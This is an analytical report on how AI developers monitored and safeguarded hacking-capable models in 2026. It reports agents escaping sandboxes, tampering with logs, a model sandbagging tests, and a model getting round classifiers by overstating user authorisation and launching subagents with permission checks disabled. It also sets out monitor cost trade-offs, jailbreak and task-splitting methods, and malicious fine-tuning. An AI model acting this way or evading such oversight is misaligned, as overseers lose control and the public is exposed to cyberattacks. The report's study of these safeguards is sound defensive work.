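In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

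OpenAI's agents had to break out of their environment, while Anthropic's were online from the start. Anthropic's testers could have caught this by checking the connection before each run. Telling a model that everything is simulated is also dangerous if it isn't true, because the model then has a reason to dismiss signs that it is harming someone.

### What OpenAI changed

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at tasks) for the latest models OpenAI planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while staff trained smaller models and tested their behaviour. OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking in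 OpenAI's own policy.

After OpenAI restricted Astra further on August 7, computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to research on other models. Restricting one model can therefore push work onto models with weaker protections. OpenAI's new monitoring rule partly avoids this because it covers every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

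OpenAI also began moving code written by models into stronger sandboxes, and redesigned the network so that control of one task or shared service should not be enough to reach the internet. In July, control of one shared service had been enough, and OpenAI has since removed that service from the research environment.

#### Monitoring in stages

OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which these models use tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) names the layers of the system, which work roughly as follows:

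1. Activation probes, small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, run on every token it produces.
2. A language model reviews what the probes flag.
3. An investigative agent looks further, followed if necessary by a larger automated investigation of the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the whole sequence of events.
4. If the concern remains, the system alerts people.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors raising a concern. The most serious alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, go to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could still do a lot of damage in an hour, but staff who are unsure now have to stop the work, which they let continue in June.

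The system was soon tested on September 20, when an agent in training reached the internet through a badly configured service and asked an outside chatbot a question. The monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that it took two and a half hours to stop the work. If this counted as one of the most serious alerts, the 30-minute rule failed. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking.

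OpenAI has also built a central off switch. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers every research task that runs a model and stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The switch acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's scaffold has no off switch or an agent has rewritten the scaffold. The models also stop if Control Room itself fails.

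A fast shutdown switch saves little time if people take two hours to decide whether to use it. OpenAI has removed that delay for one kind of emergency by automatically stopping research work when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

### What monitoring costs

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much inference compute (the computing power for running models) as the monitored activity. The percentage varied considerably between tasks.

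If agents use 100 units of compute on research, their monitors use about 20. If research compute grows tenfold and monitoring stays at 20% of it, the monitors need 200 units, twice what the research used before. A developer that could fund monitoring before should still be able to, since the share hasn't changed. But it will be more tempted to exempt some runs, because 200 units could power many experiments. To keep monitoring at 20 units, the developer would have to cut the rate to 2%.

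The median OpenAI researcher used just over $600 worth of AI a day at list prices in mid-August, and $2,400 worth by October. If total use grew at that pace, it would rise tenfold in less than four months.

Cheaper monitoring is possible in principle, because the expensive stages see only a small part of the activity. The total rate is

*c*₀ + *f*₁*c*₁ + *f*₂*c*₂

where *c*₀ is the cost of the probes, *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the shares of activity that go to a reviewer and to a full investigation, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of those two steps relative to the work they examine. Suppose the probes cost 1%. They send 20% of activity to a reviewer that costs half as much as the work it reads, and 2% goes on to an investigation that costs 4.5 times as much as the work. The total is 1% + 10% + 9% = 20%. These figures are invented, since OpenAI's August estimate gives only the total.

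The table shows what three changes would do to that total, and to the bill after tenfold growth.

| Change | Rate | Units after tenfold growth | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 200 | – |
| Better probes send on a quarter as much activity | 5.75% | 57.5 | Someone has to develop them |
| Reviewers and investigators at half the cost | 10.5% | 105 | Weaker models may miss more |
| Full monitoring of a random tenth of runs | 2% | 20 | Nobody watches the other 90% |

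Better probes look the most promising, if they send less on because they raise fewer false alarms. A developer could save just as much by making the existing probes less sensitive, but would miss more real problems.

Random checks can work well against misbehaviour that spreads. If 20 agents are using a forbidden message board, a one-in-ten sample has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one of them. A single agent that steals the model's weights in one run would escape the sample nine times out of ten, so random checks are a poor choice for agents with access to anything that valuable.

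The calculations don't include people's time. If the monitors raise five serious alerts a day and each takes half an hour to check, ten times as many alerts would take 25 hours to check every day. The developer would need more staff, fewer false alarms or more automatic stops.

Newer models may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra, which it has since released to the public, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model's written reasoning reveals less about its plans, the later stages may need to investigate more cases to catch the same number of problems. OpenAI now also monitors customers' use of Astra whenever the model has tools, "with significant compute cost". A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

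### When staff start using the model

By November, OpenAI had divided a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An environment cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment (training the model to behave as intended), classifiers and monitoring |
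| Public release | Whatever users connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of suspicious accounts |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It has its strongest models attack the isolated environment to find weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between isolated tasks. These results show why isolation also needs monitoring.

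Internal deployment removes most of that isolation. Before deploying a model internally, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of real coding sessions. Staff then use the model with the same classifiers that apply to the public, and those who write code with it normally have to turn on Auto-Review, in which a second model checks risky actions. OpenAI monitors all internal use and looks especially for attempts to send confidential data out of the company.

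Some misbehaviour shows up only over many steps. For one long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user reviews it. When staff replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of its actions. Those were known failures, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle new ones.

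Agents deployed internally can also change the software that researchers use, which may include the safeguards. The monitors, their logs and the off switch therefore need to be separated from the agents in the same way as the supervisor program in Ouroboros. A developer should also repeat the alignment tests with the scaffolds its staff use, since OpenAI's hundredfold difference came from the scaffold and instructions alone.

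### Criticism and the companies' replies

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at GovAI, argued in September that safeguards for internal use lag behind those for public use. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports Chan's view that models inside the companies have often had little safety testing, and that published tests may not represent how the companies use them. Chan thought running models with "cyber safeguards off" might have contributed to the recent incidents.

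OpenAI has acknowledged that it intentionally left its safeguards off in the ExploitGym test, and Anthropic has acknowledged that its models ran without the monitoring and classifiers it applies to public use.

Both companies had a legitimate reason to remove safeguards, but only those that interfere with measuring a model's full ability. That reason doesn't justify switching off a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and alerts staff when the agent leaves its sandbox, because the monitor doesn't lower the score on the assigned tasks.

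Manning also said that OpenAI's agents had tried to cover their tracks by altering records of their reasoning. OpenAI confirms that some tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and logs, but says that no attempt it saw affected the records its monitors read. It found little sign that the agents were trying to fool people rather than the automatic grader. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". This is a serious objection because three of OpenAI's four monitoring layers use AI models to judge other models. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which should reveal some of their errors.

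Some people at OpenAI also want stricter rules. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. This rule would have covered the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

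OpenAI is still working on the framework and describes full safety cases as an aspiration. Anthropic's policy already requires a written report within 30 days on some of the riskier models it uses internally. But at both companies, the staff who run the models are usually the first to know when something goes wrong, and sometimes they find out late. For example, Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in three days before OpenAI received the alert that led it to its own agents.

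## Which safeguards still work when users build the scaffold?

Before release, a developer chooses the software that runs around its model. After release, customers choose it, and their scaffolds may lack the instructions and controls that restrained the model. A developer that hosts its model still has the safeguards it trained into the weights and those it runs on its own servers. With an open-weight model, only the trained safeguards remain, and users can undo much of that training.

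Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different protections. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for hacking and biology, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, where some of these are looser. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, which came out in September, gives unusually detailed figures on how its hosted safeguards did in tests.

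### Trained refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and that training stays in the weights whatever scaffold a user builds. But whether a model refuses also depends on the text it receives, most of which comes from the scaffold. Anthropic measured this effect with single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with its classifiers switched off. It sent each request both through its API (the interface that customers' software uses) with no standing instructions, and through its chat service, claude.ai, whose instructions include safety advice.

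| Model | Safe response to harmful requests: API | Same, claude.ai | Refusal of harmless requests: API | Same, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Fable 5.1 gave unsafe responses about 11 times as often without Anthropic's instructions as with them. The grading was strict, and many of the failing answers discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. Even so, the instructions, a few lines that any customer can leave out, made more difference than the choice of model. Even on claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused only about one harmless request in 300, so refusals were a very small burden on honest users.

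The model was less reliable in long conversations, where Anthropic's reviewers saw it sometimes help before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relax a limit it had already set. It also accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. A scaffold can attach such a claim to every request, so the user doesn't have to type it each time. Refusals can also weaken unintentionally, as they did in the coding agent that kept notes on its past work.

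### Classifiers

A classifier runs on the developer's servers, so a customer's scaffold can't remove it. Fable 5.1's classifier for hacking has two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged conversation, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it.

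The difficulty is that defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts requests about hacking into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware. Fable's classifiers aim to block all of these.
- High-risk work that security professionals also do, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. Anthropic blocks this too, until it has better ways to limit it to people it can trust.
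- Low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can also find. Many requests go through, but the classifiers still stop a large fraction.
- Ordinary defence, such as debugging and installing patches. Any block here is probably a false alarm.

According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic blocked more probably harmless requests for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Anthropic calls this buffer between kinds of request a "safety margin", but the term here does not refer to the gap between a model's ability and a threshold.

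The buffer makes the model less useful to honest users. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scores 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench because the hacking safeguards fire on tasks that have nothing to do with hacking. This gap is about as large as the gain from some of the better scaffolds in the earlier comparisons.

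False alarms also limit what a developer can do with a flag. Suppose 100 of a million daily sessions are malicious, and the classifiers flag 99% of those and 5% of the rest. They flag about 50,000 sessions, of which only about one in 500 is malicious. The developer can interrupt all of these sessions, but it needs other evidence before it bans an account.

Anthropic has since reduced the false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests that set off Fable 5's safeguards by about 85%. Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5. Fable 5.1 also lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source.

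#### Attacks that adapt

Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially everything in a fixed set of harmful examples. An attacker who is blocked will try something else, so Anthropic also tests the classifiers with an automated attacker, a language model that doesn't refuse requests. Its scaffold lets it call the protected model up to 400 times, see which calls the safeguards block, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A program checks whether the attacker achieved a harmful goal on a simulated system. Fable 5.1 withstood these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

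This is the right kind of test when scaffolds are easy to build, but a determined user could make far more than 400 calls. A scaffold that rewrites itself could also carry lessons from one session to the next. Testers should therefore keep increasing the number of calls the attacker can make until its success rate levels off, as they would when testing hacking ability.

Governments, private testers and Anthropic's teams also spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak, which is a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have beaten the safeguards soon after launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

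Amazon researchers found a narrower way around the safeguards, which got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a family of open-weight models.

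Anthropic and its partners have proposed a severity scale to settle such disputes. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easy it is to find. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that made a model find a famous flaw would have been serious in 2021, before any other tool could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

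Scaffolds can raise or lower these scores. A good scaffold reduces the effort an attack requires, which makes a jailbreak more severe. But if the public gets better scaffolds for weaker models, "existing tools" improve, and the same jailbreak gives an attacker less of an advantage over them. The severity score of each jailbreak could then fall even as attacks in general become easier.

### Handing over to a weaker model

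When the classifiers flag a request to Fable, the system usually passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing, so a programmer who sets off a false alarm still gets an answer. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi defends this arrangement by arguing that a developer that could not release Fable with safeguards would not release it at all, and users would then get Opus for every request instead of 5% of them.

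The classifiers fired consistently on Anthropic's hacking tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

The danger then depends on what the older model can do, and scaffolds can still make that model more capable. According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. A developer that uses this safeguard therefore has to keep testing the fallback model with new scaffolds, although the company rules on reassessment focus mostly on new and more capable models. Without those tests, Opus 4.8 could become considerably more dangerous than it was when Anthropic chose it as the fallback.

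Anthropic also tells users when it has switched models. Honest users need to know this, but the notice gives an attacker's scaffold immediate feedback on which requests to rephrase.

The model can also work around safeguards when the user isn't malicious. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model had in rare cases got around classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched subagents with the permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. But a search that selects scaffolds by how many tasks they finish could preserve such a workaround.

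### Checks on people and accounts

#### Monitoring

Developers look for patterns that no single request reveals, such as an account that probes hundreds of networks in a night. They need to keep records to do this. Fable 5 came with a 30-day data retention policy, which some companies can't accept for confidential work. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that in September Anthropic introduced automated monitoring on business customers' own cloud systems, so it doesn't need to retain their data, though it will still analyse some of it. Reading long sessions also takes computing power, as OpenAI found with its own staff.

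Better scaffolds change what a monitor should look for. Anthropic expects requests to become a poorer guide to how dangerous a user is, because more people will use advanced techniques. It expects the most dangerous users to stand out by the scaffolds they build to link the stages of an attack. The developer can't see a customer's scaffold, but it can see signs of one, such as many parallel sessions or replies from one session appearing in another. A professional security tester's scaffold may leave the same signs, so the developer also needs to know who the customer is.

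#### Identity checks and limits

Identity checks let a developer relax its safeguards for people with a good reason to need the full model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Large companies can usually prove who they are, but an independent researcher or a small charity may find it harder and has to use the restricted model in the meantime. Users can't easily forge a company's credentials with a scaffold, but they can run the scaffold on a stolen account or on access resold by a verified customer.

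Rate limits cap how much an account can use, which restrains hacking agents in particular because they benefit so much from long runs. But an efficient scaffold gets more out of the same allowance. One scaffold halved the tokens Kimi K3 needed for each solved coding task. A user can also spread a project over several accounts or several days. Rate limits therefore slow attackers down without stopping them, and they delay honest customers with big jobs just as much.

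#### Withdrawing access

The developer can close an account or, in the extreme case, withdraw a model. On June 12, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended both for everyone. The US government had ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals at once after learning of the Amazon findings, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. Anthropic restored access to Fable on July 1.

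No scaffold can get around withdrawal while it lasts, because no server is running the model. But every customer lost access to Fable for nearly three weeks, and the vast majority had done nothing wrong. A better identity system would have let Anthropic act more selectively. Users also keep everything they have already made, so an attacker whose account closes still has the scaffold, and self-improved scaffolds often work with another company's model.

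### Projects made of harmless parts

All the checks on single requests can miss a harmful project if a scaffold divides it into parts that look harmless and sends them in separate sessions, from separate accounts or to separate models. No request contains the harmful purpose, so the classifier may be right about every one.

Anthropic's system card reports that Trajectory Labs, a company that attacks safeguards under contract, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. The company never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. In ten sessions, though, its testers split the job into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing a flaw or explaining how a type of flaw works, and never showed Fable the overall aim or the target. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim.

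Six of the ten sessions led to no working exploit. The other four did, but only after a second, less capable model supplied the steps that turned the material into an exploit. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do something similar unaided. If that is right, Fable's contribution was unimportant. Giving the weaker model the same task without Fable's help would test this.

Stricter classifiers are a poor answer. Suppose a project has 20 parts, each with an independent 1% chance of setting off a false alarm. The chance that all 20 pass is 0.99^20, or 82%. If the developer makes the classifier sensitive enough to flag 5% of such requests, 36% of projects would still get through, and honest users would face five times as many interruptions.

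Looking at whole sessions helps more, because parts that reveal nothing on their own may form a pattern. The developer can try to link accounts that share payment details or exchange code. It can also focus on the step where someone combines the parts and chooses a target, since that is hardest to disguise. In the Trajectory Labs sessions, the testers needed the second model for this step.

The defence therefore depends partly on how good the attacker's unprotected model is. If the best freely available model can't assemble the parts, strict safeguards on the hosted model prevent the whole project. As open-weight models and their scaffolds improve, attackers need less from the hosted model, and their remaining requests look more ordinary. Developers can't see requests sent to a rival's model or to one running on the attacker's own computer. Companies could share information about suspicious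 customers, which would catch some projects spread across hosted services but none of the work done offline.

### What attackers have done

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic concluded that a group backed by the Chinese state had built a framework around Claude Code and used it to target about 30 organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, from examining networks to sorting stolen data, and people stepped in at only a few decision points in each campaign.

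The operators told Claude that it worked for a security firm doing legitimate testing, and their framework split the attack into small technical tasks that seemed routine out of context. Both methods got past Claude's trained refusals. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, closed accounts as it found them, and warned the victims. Account monitoring therefore caught an attack that checks on individual requests had missed, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

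Claude also sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results, which slowed the campaign. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so the same framework could probably do more now than it did in 2025. In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100. The campaign stood out because of its scaffold rather than the number of techniques it used.

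Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, warns that Anthropic can only see misuse of its own models, and that the most capable attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. A year later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported attackers doing much the same. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (summarised in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use agent frameworks that security professionals built to test defences, and pair them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

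Open models and resold access defeat different safeguards. Users of an open model can remove any classifier or account monitoring. A reseller's customers still send their requests to the developer's servers, where classifiers apply. But the developer has checked someone else's identity, and if it closes the reseller's account, the reseller opens another.

The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness being exploited in these attacks, and it thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. The frameworks are fast, thorough and cheap, but they are noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Its evidence therefore shows scaffolds making known attacks more common, but does not yet show ordinary criminals doing what only experts could do before.

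### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer enforce rate limits or identity checks on the copies, or withdraw them. Users can also remove filters and refusals, and Irregular's agent removed one refusal while repairing something else. Developers therefore learn little about the model an attacker would use by testing the version they publish.

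#### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried to measure the attacker's version before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the method, malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025):

1. They trained the model to stop refusing, by rewarding it for complying with harmful requests.
2. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with a web browser as a tool.
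3. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden text.
4. They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that was below the company's High threshold in both areas, and with other open-weight models.

The fine-tuned model did worse than o3. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it did not advance the frontier much. Three groups of outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach the High capability level even after fine-tuning. OpenAI then published the weights.

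This is a much better test than asking the published model harmful questions, because few attackers can fine-tune a model as well as OpenAI's own staff. But the team used scaffolds from 2025, and outsiders have since built others, such as *SIA*, around the same model. Repeating the test today might produce a higher score, but OpenAI could no longer respond to a bad result by keeping the weights private.

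Comparing a new model with other open models can also understate the risk, because small increases compound. If each release is 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one before it, 14 releases roughly double the danger.

#### What developers have done since

Developers have tried to make some dangerous abilities harder to restore, for example by leaving the relevant knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, far more than refusal training usually withstands, and the filtering did not weaken their other abilities.

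But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. A scaffold with a search tool can put it there, so filtering is weakest against users who build good scaffolds. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because hacking draws on the same programming skill that makes a model useful.

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss in a similar way. In October 2025 it also published gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that check text against a written policy. These models help a company that wants to run an open model responsibly, but an attacker can leave them out.

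DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of several leading open-weight models, published a safety assessment with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate and reported that its external risk-control system made the model much safer. That system covers only DeepSeek's own service, so people who download the weights have to supply their own. None of these measures replaces worst-case fine-tuning, because they don't show how capable the model becomes once someone removes its protections.

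#### How far open models trail

The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones by some months. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months in October 2025, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a range of four to eight months that December. The lag depends on the task and on which tests are compared.

AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking doubles every 4.7 months. If open models follow closed ones at that pace with a lag of three months, the best closed model has a time horizon 2^(3/4.7) ≈ 1.6 times as long as the best open model's. With a lag of eight months, it is 3.3 times as long. Both gaps are smaller than the sevenfold gain AISI got by raising the token limit, so an attacker with an open model, a good scaffold and a large budget may do better than one who uses a stronger hosted model for short runs.

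### The case for and against publishing weights

Supporters of open release argue first that it lets anyone examine the weights, repeat a developer's tests and look for faults the developer missed. Much of the research on scaffolds depends on open weights, because a fair comparison requires a model that won't change during the experiment. Hu and colleagues, for example, used open-weight models for their comparisons.

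Open models also help defenders. A hospital can use one to search its software for flaws without sending confidential code to another company, waiting for approval, or having a classifier interrupt the work. Wide access prevents a few companies from deciding who gets the best tools. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic of Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 who says that concentrating such abilities "fundamentally slows scientific and technological progress".

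The main objection to releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. A hosted model's developer can respond to a dangerous new scaffold by adding a classifier, closing accounts or switching the model off. An open-weight developer has to judge correctly, before release, how dangerous the model could become with every scaffold and fine-tuning method that people will apply for as long as they use it. METR's tests of GPT-4 showed that fine-tuning can add far more capability than a scaffold does.

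Recent evidence is mixed on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders for now. An attacker can run an agent unsupervised and ignore most of its mistakes, but a hospital has to check any changes an agent makes to its systems. At that point software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks.

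The case for open release is strongest for models well below the danger thresholds, where the benefits are large and even a big, unexpected gain in capability would do limited harm. It is weakest for models whose hacking ability is near a threshold, because an attacker with just one good scaffold could exploit vulnerabilities during the months defenders need to install patches.

### What this means for the safety margin

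In the earlier margin formula, *D* > *G* × *E*, *G* is the gain from later improvements, and how the developer releases the model determines how long a period *G* has to cover. Suppose scaffolds and other outside work double a model's effective compute each year, and the test could be wrong by a factor of two (*E* = 2).

| Release | Period to cover | Gain, *G* | Required distance, *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
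| Hosted, with a new assessment every six months | 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Open weights, until better open models replace it | 2 years | 4 | 8 |
| Open weights, for as long as people use it | 5 years | 32 | 64 |

The doubling is invented. The real rate could be much higher at first and should fall to zero as the model reaches the limit of its abilities. Fine-tuning would raise the figures for open weights further. But with any steady growth, the required distance rises very quickly.

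The two open-weight rows reflect a disagreement. A developer may argue that its model stops adding to the danger once people can download a better one, so it needs to consider only about the next two years. That is reasonable only if the better model is itself safe to publish. Otherwise, the developer is excusing its own unsafe release by pointing to someone else's.

A hosted model can be above the threshold if its safeguards are good enough, but the developer then needs a margin in the safeguards and has to compare the effort they withstood in tests with the effort attackers can apply. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours is a serious test against a person working alone. A hundred agents running over a weekend work 4,800 hours, about 65 times as much. An hour of an agent's work may be worth less than an hour of an expert's, but it is also far cheaper. Test budgets for safeguards therefore have to grow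 as attackers' agents improve.

Safeguards on a hosted model protect the public from its abilities only until an open model matches them. A lag of three to eight months may be long enough to patch the most important software, but not to replace the old hospital and power station machines that no longer receive patches.

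## How were the strongest hacking models released in 2026?

A staged release can give defenders some of that patching time before attackers get the same ability. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried this in 2026. Anthropic gave a model to a few dozen organisations and kept it from everyone else for two months. OpenAI released its model widely but held back the most advanced hacking functions.

### Two months for selected defenders

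Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not offer it to the public, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. The news site NCT reports that the programme has more than 40 partners.

The model was also risky without a malicious user. According to NCT, Anthropic's system card describes early versions that escaped from secured sandboxes and deliberately scored low on tests. Vetting partners does little to prevent escapes, because a model can break out of a vetted bank's sandbox as easily as anyone else's.

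Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice.

AISI estimates that the time horizon for hacking doubles every 4.7 months, so in seven months it would grow by a factor of 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8. This figure is only approximate because the two organisations measured different things, but it is well below the sevenfold gain AISI got from the best models by raising the token limit. An attacker with a slightly older model and a large budget might therefore have made up much of the difference, although older models gained less from long runs.

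Epoch AI's distinction also matters for judging how much the partners gained. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it. A model that is mainly better at exploiting flaws can help them identify which ones are urgent, but it may not help them find many more. The evidence for keeping Mythos Preview away from attackers was therefore stronger than the evidence that it would transform the partners' defences.

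#### Opening access in June

The restricted period lasted 63 days. On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. Suspicious requests to Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

Fable 5 was a newer model of the same class as Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could apply only some of what it had learned from the partners. The partners also had little reason to trick the model into helping with an attack, so their two months of work was a poor test of the public safeguards. The Amazon researchers' work after the launch was a better test, and their findings led to the suspension of both models on June 12.

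### How OpenAI rated Astra

On August 6, OpenAI concluded from experts' assessments and tests run over the previous few days that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

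Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's policy. A model reaches it for hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

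Security specialists call a flaw "zero-day" if the software's maker doesn't yet know about it and so has had no time to fix it.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains most of the evidence. The table compares Astra with its predecessor. GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitBench score and Astra's ExploitGym score come from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

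| Test | What the agent had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
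| Sandbox Bench | Break software like that which OpenAI uses in its own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (run by Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

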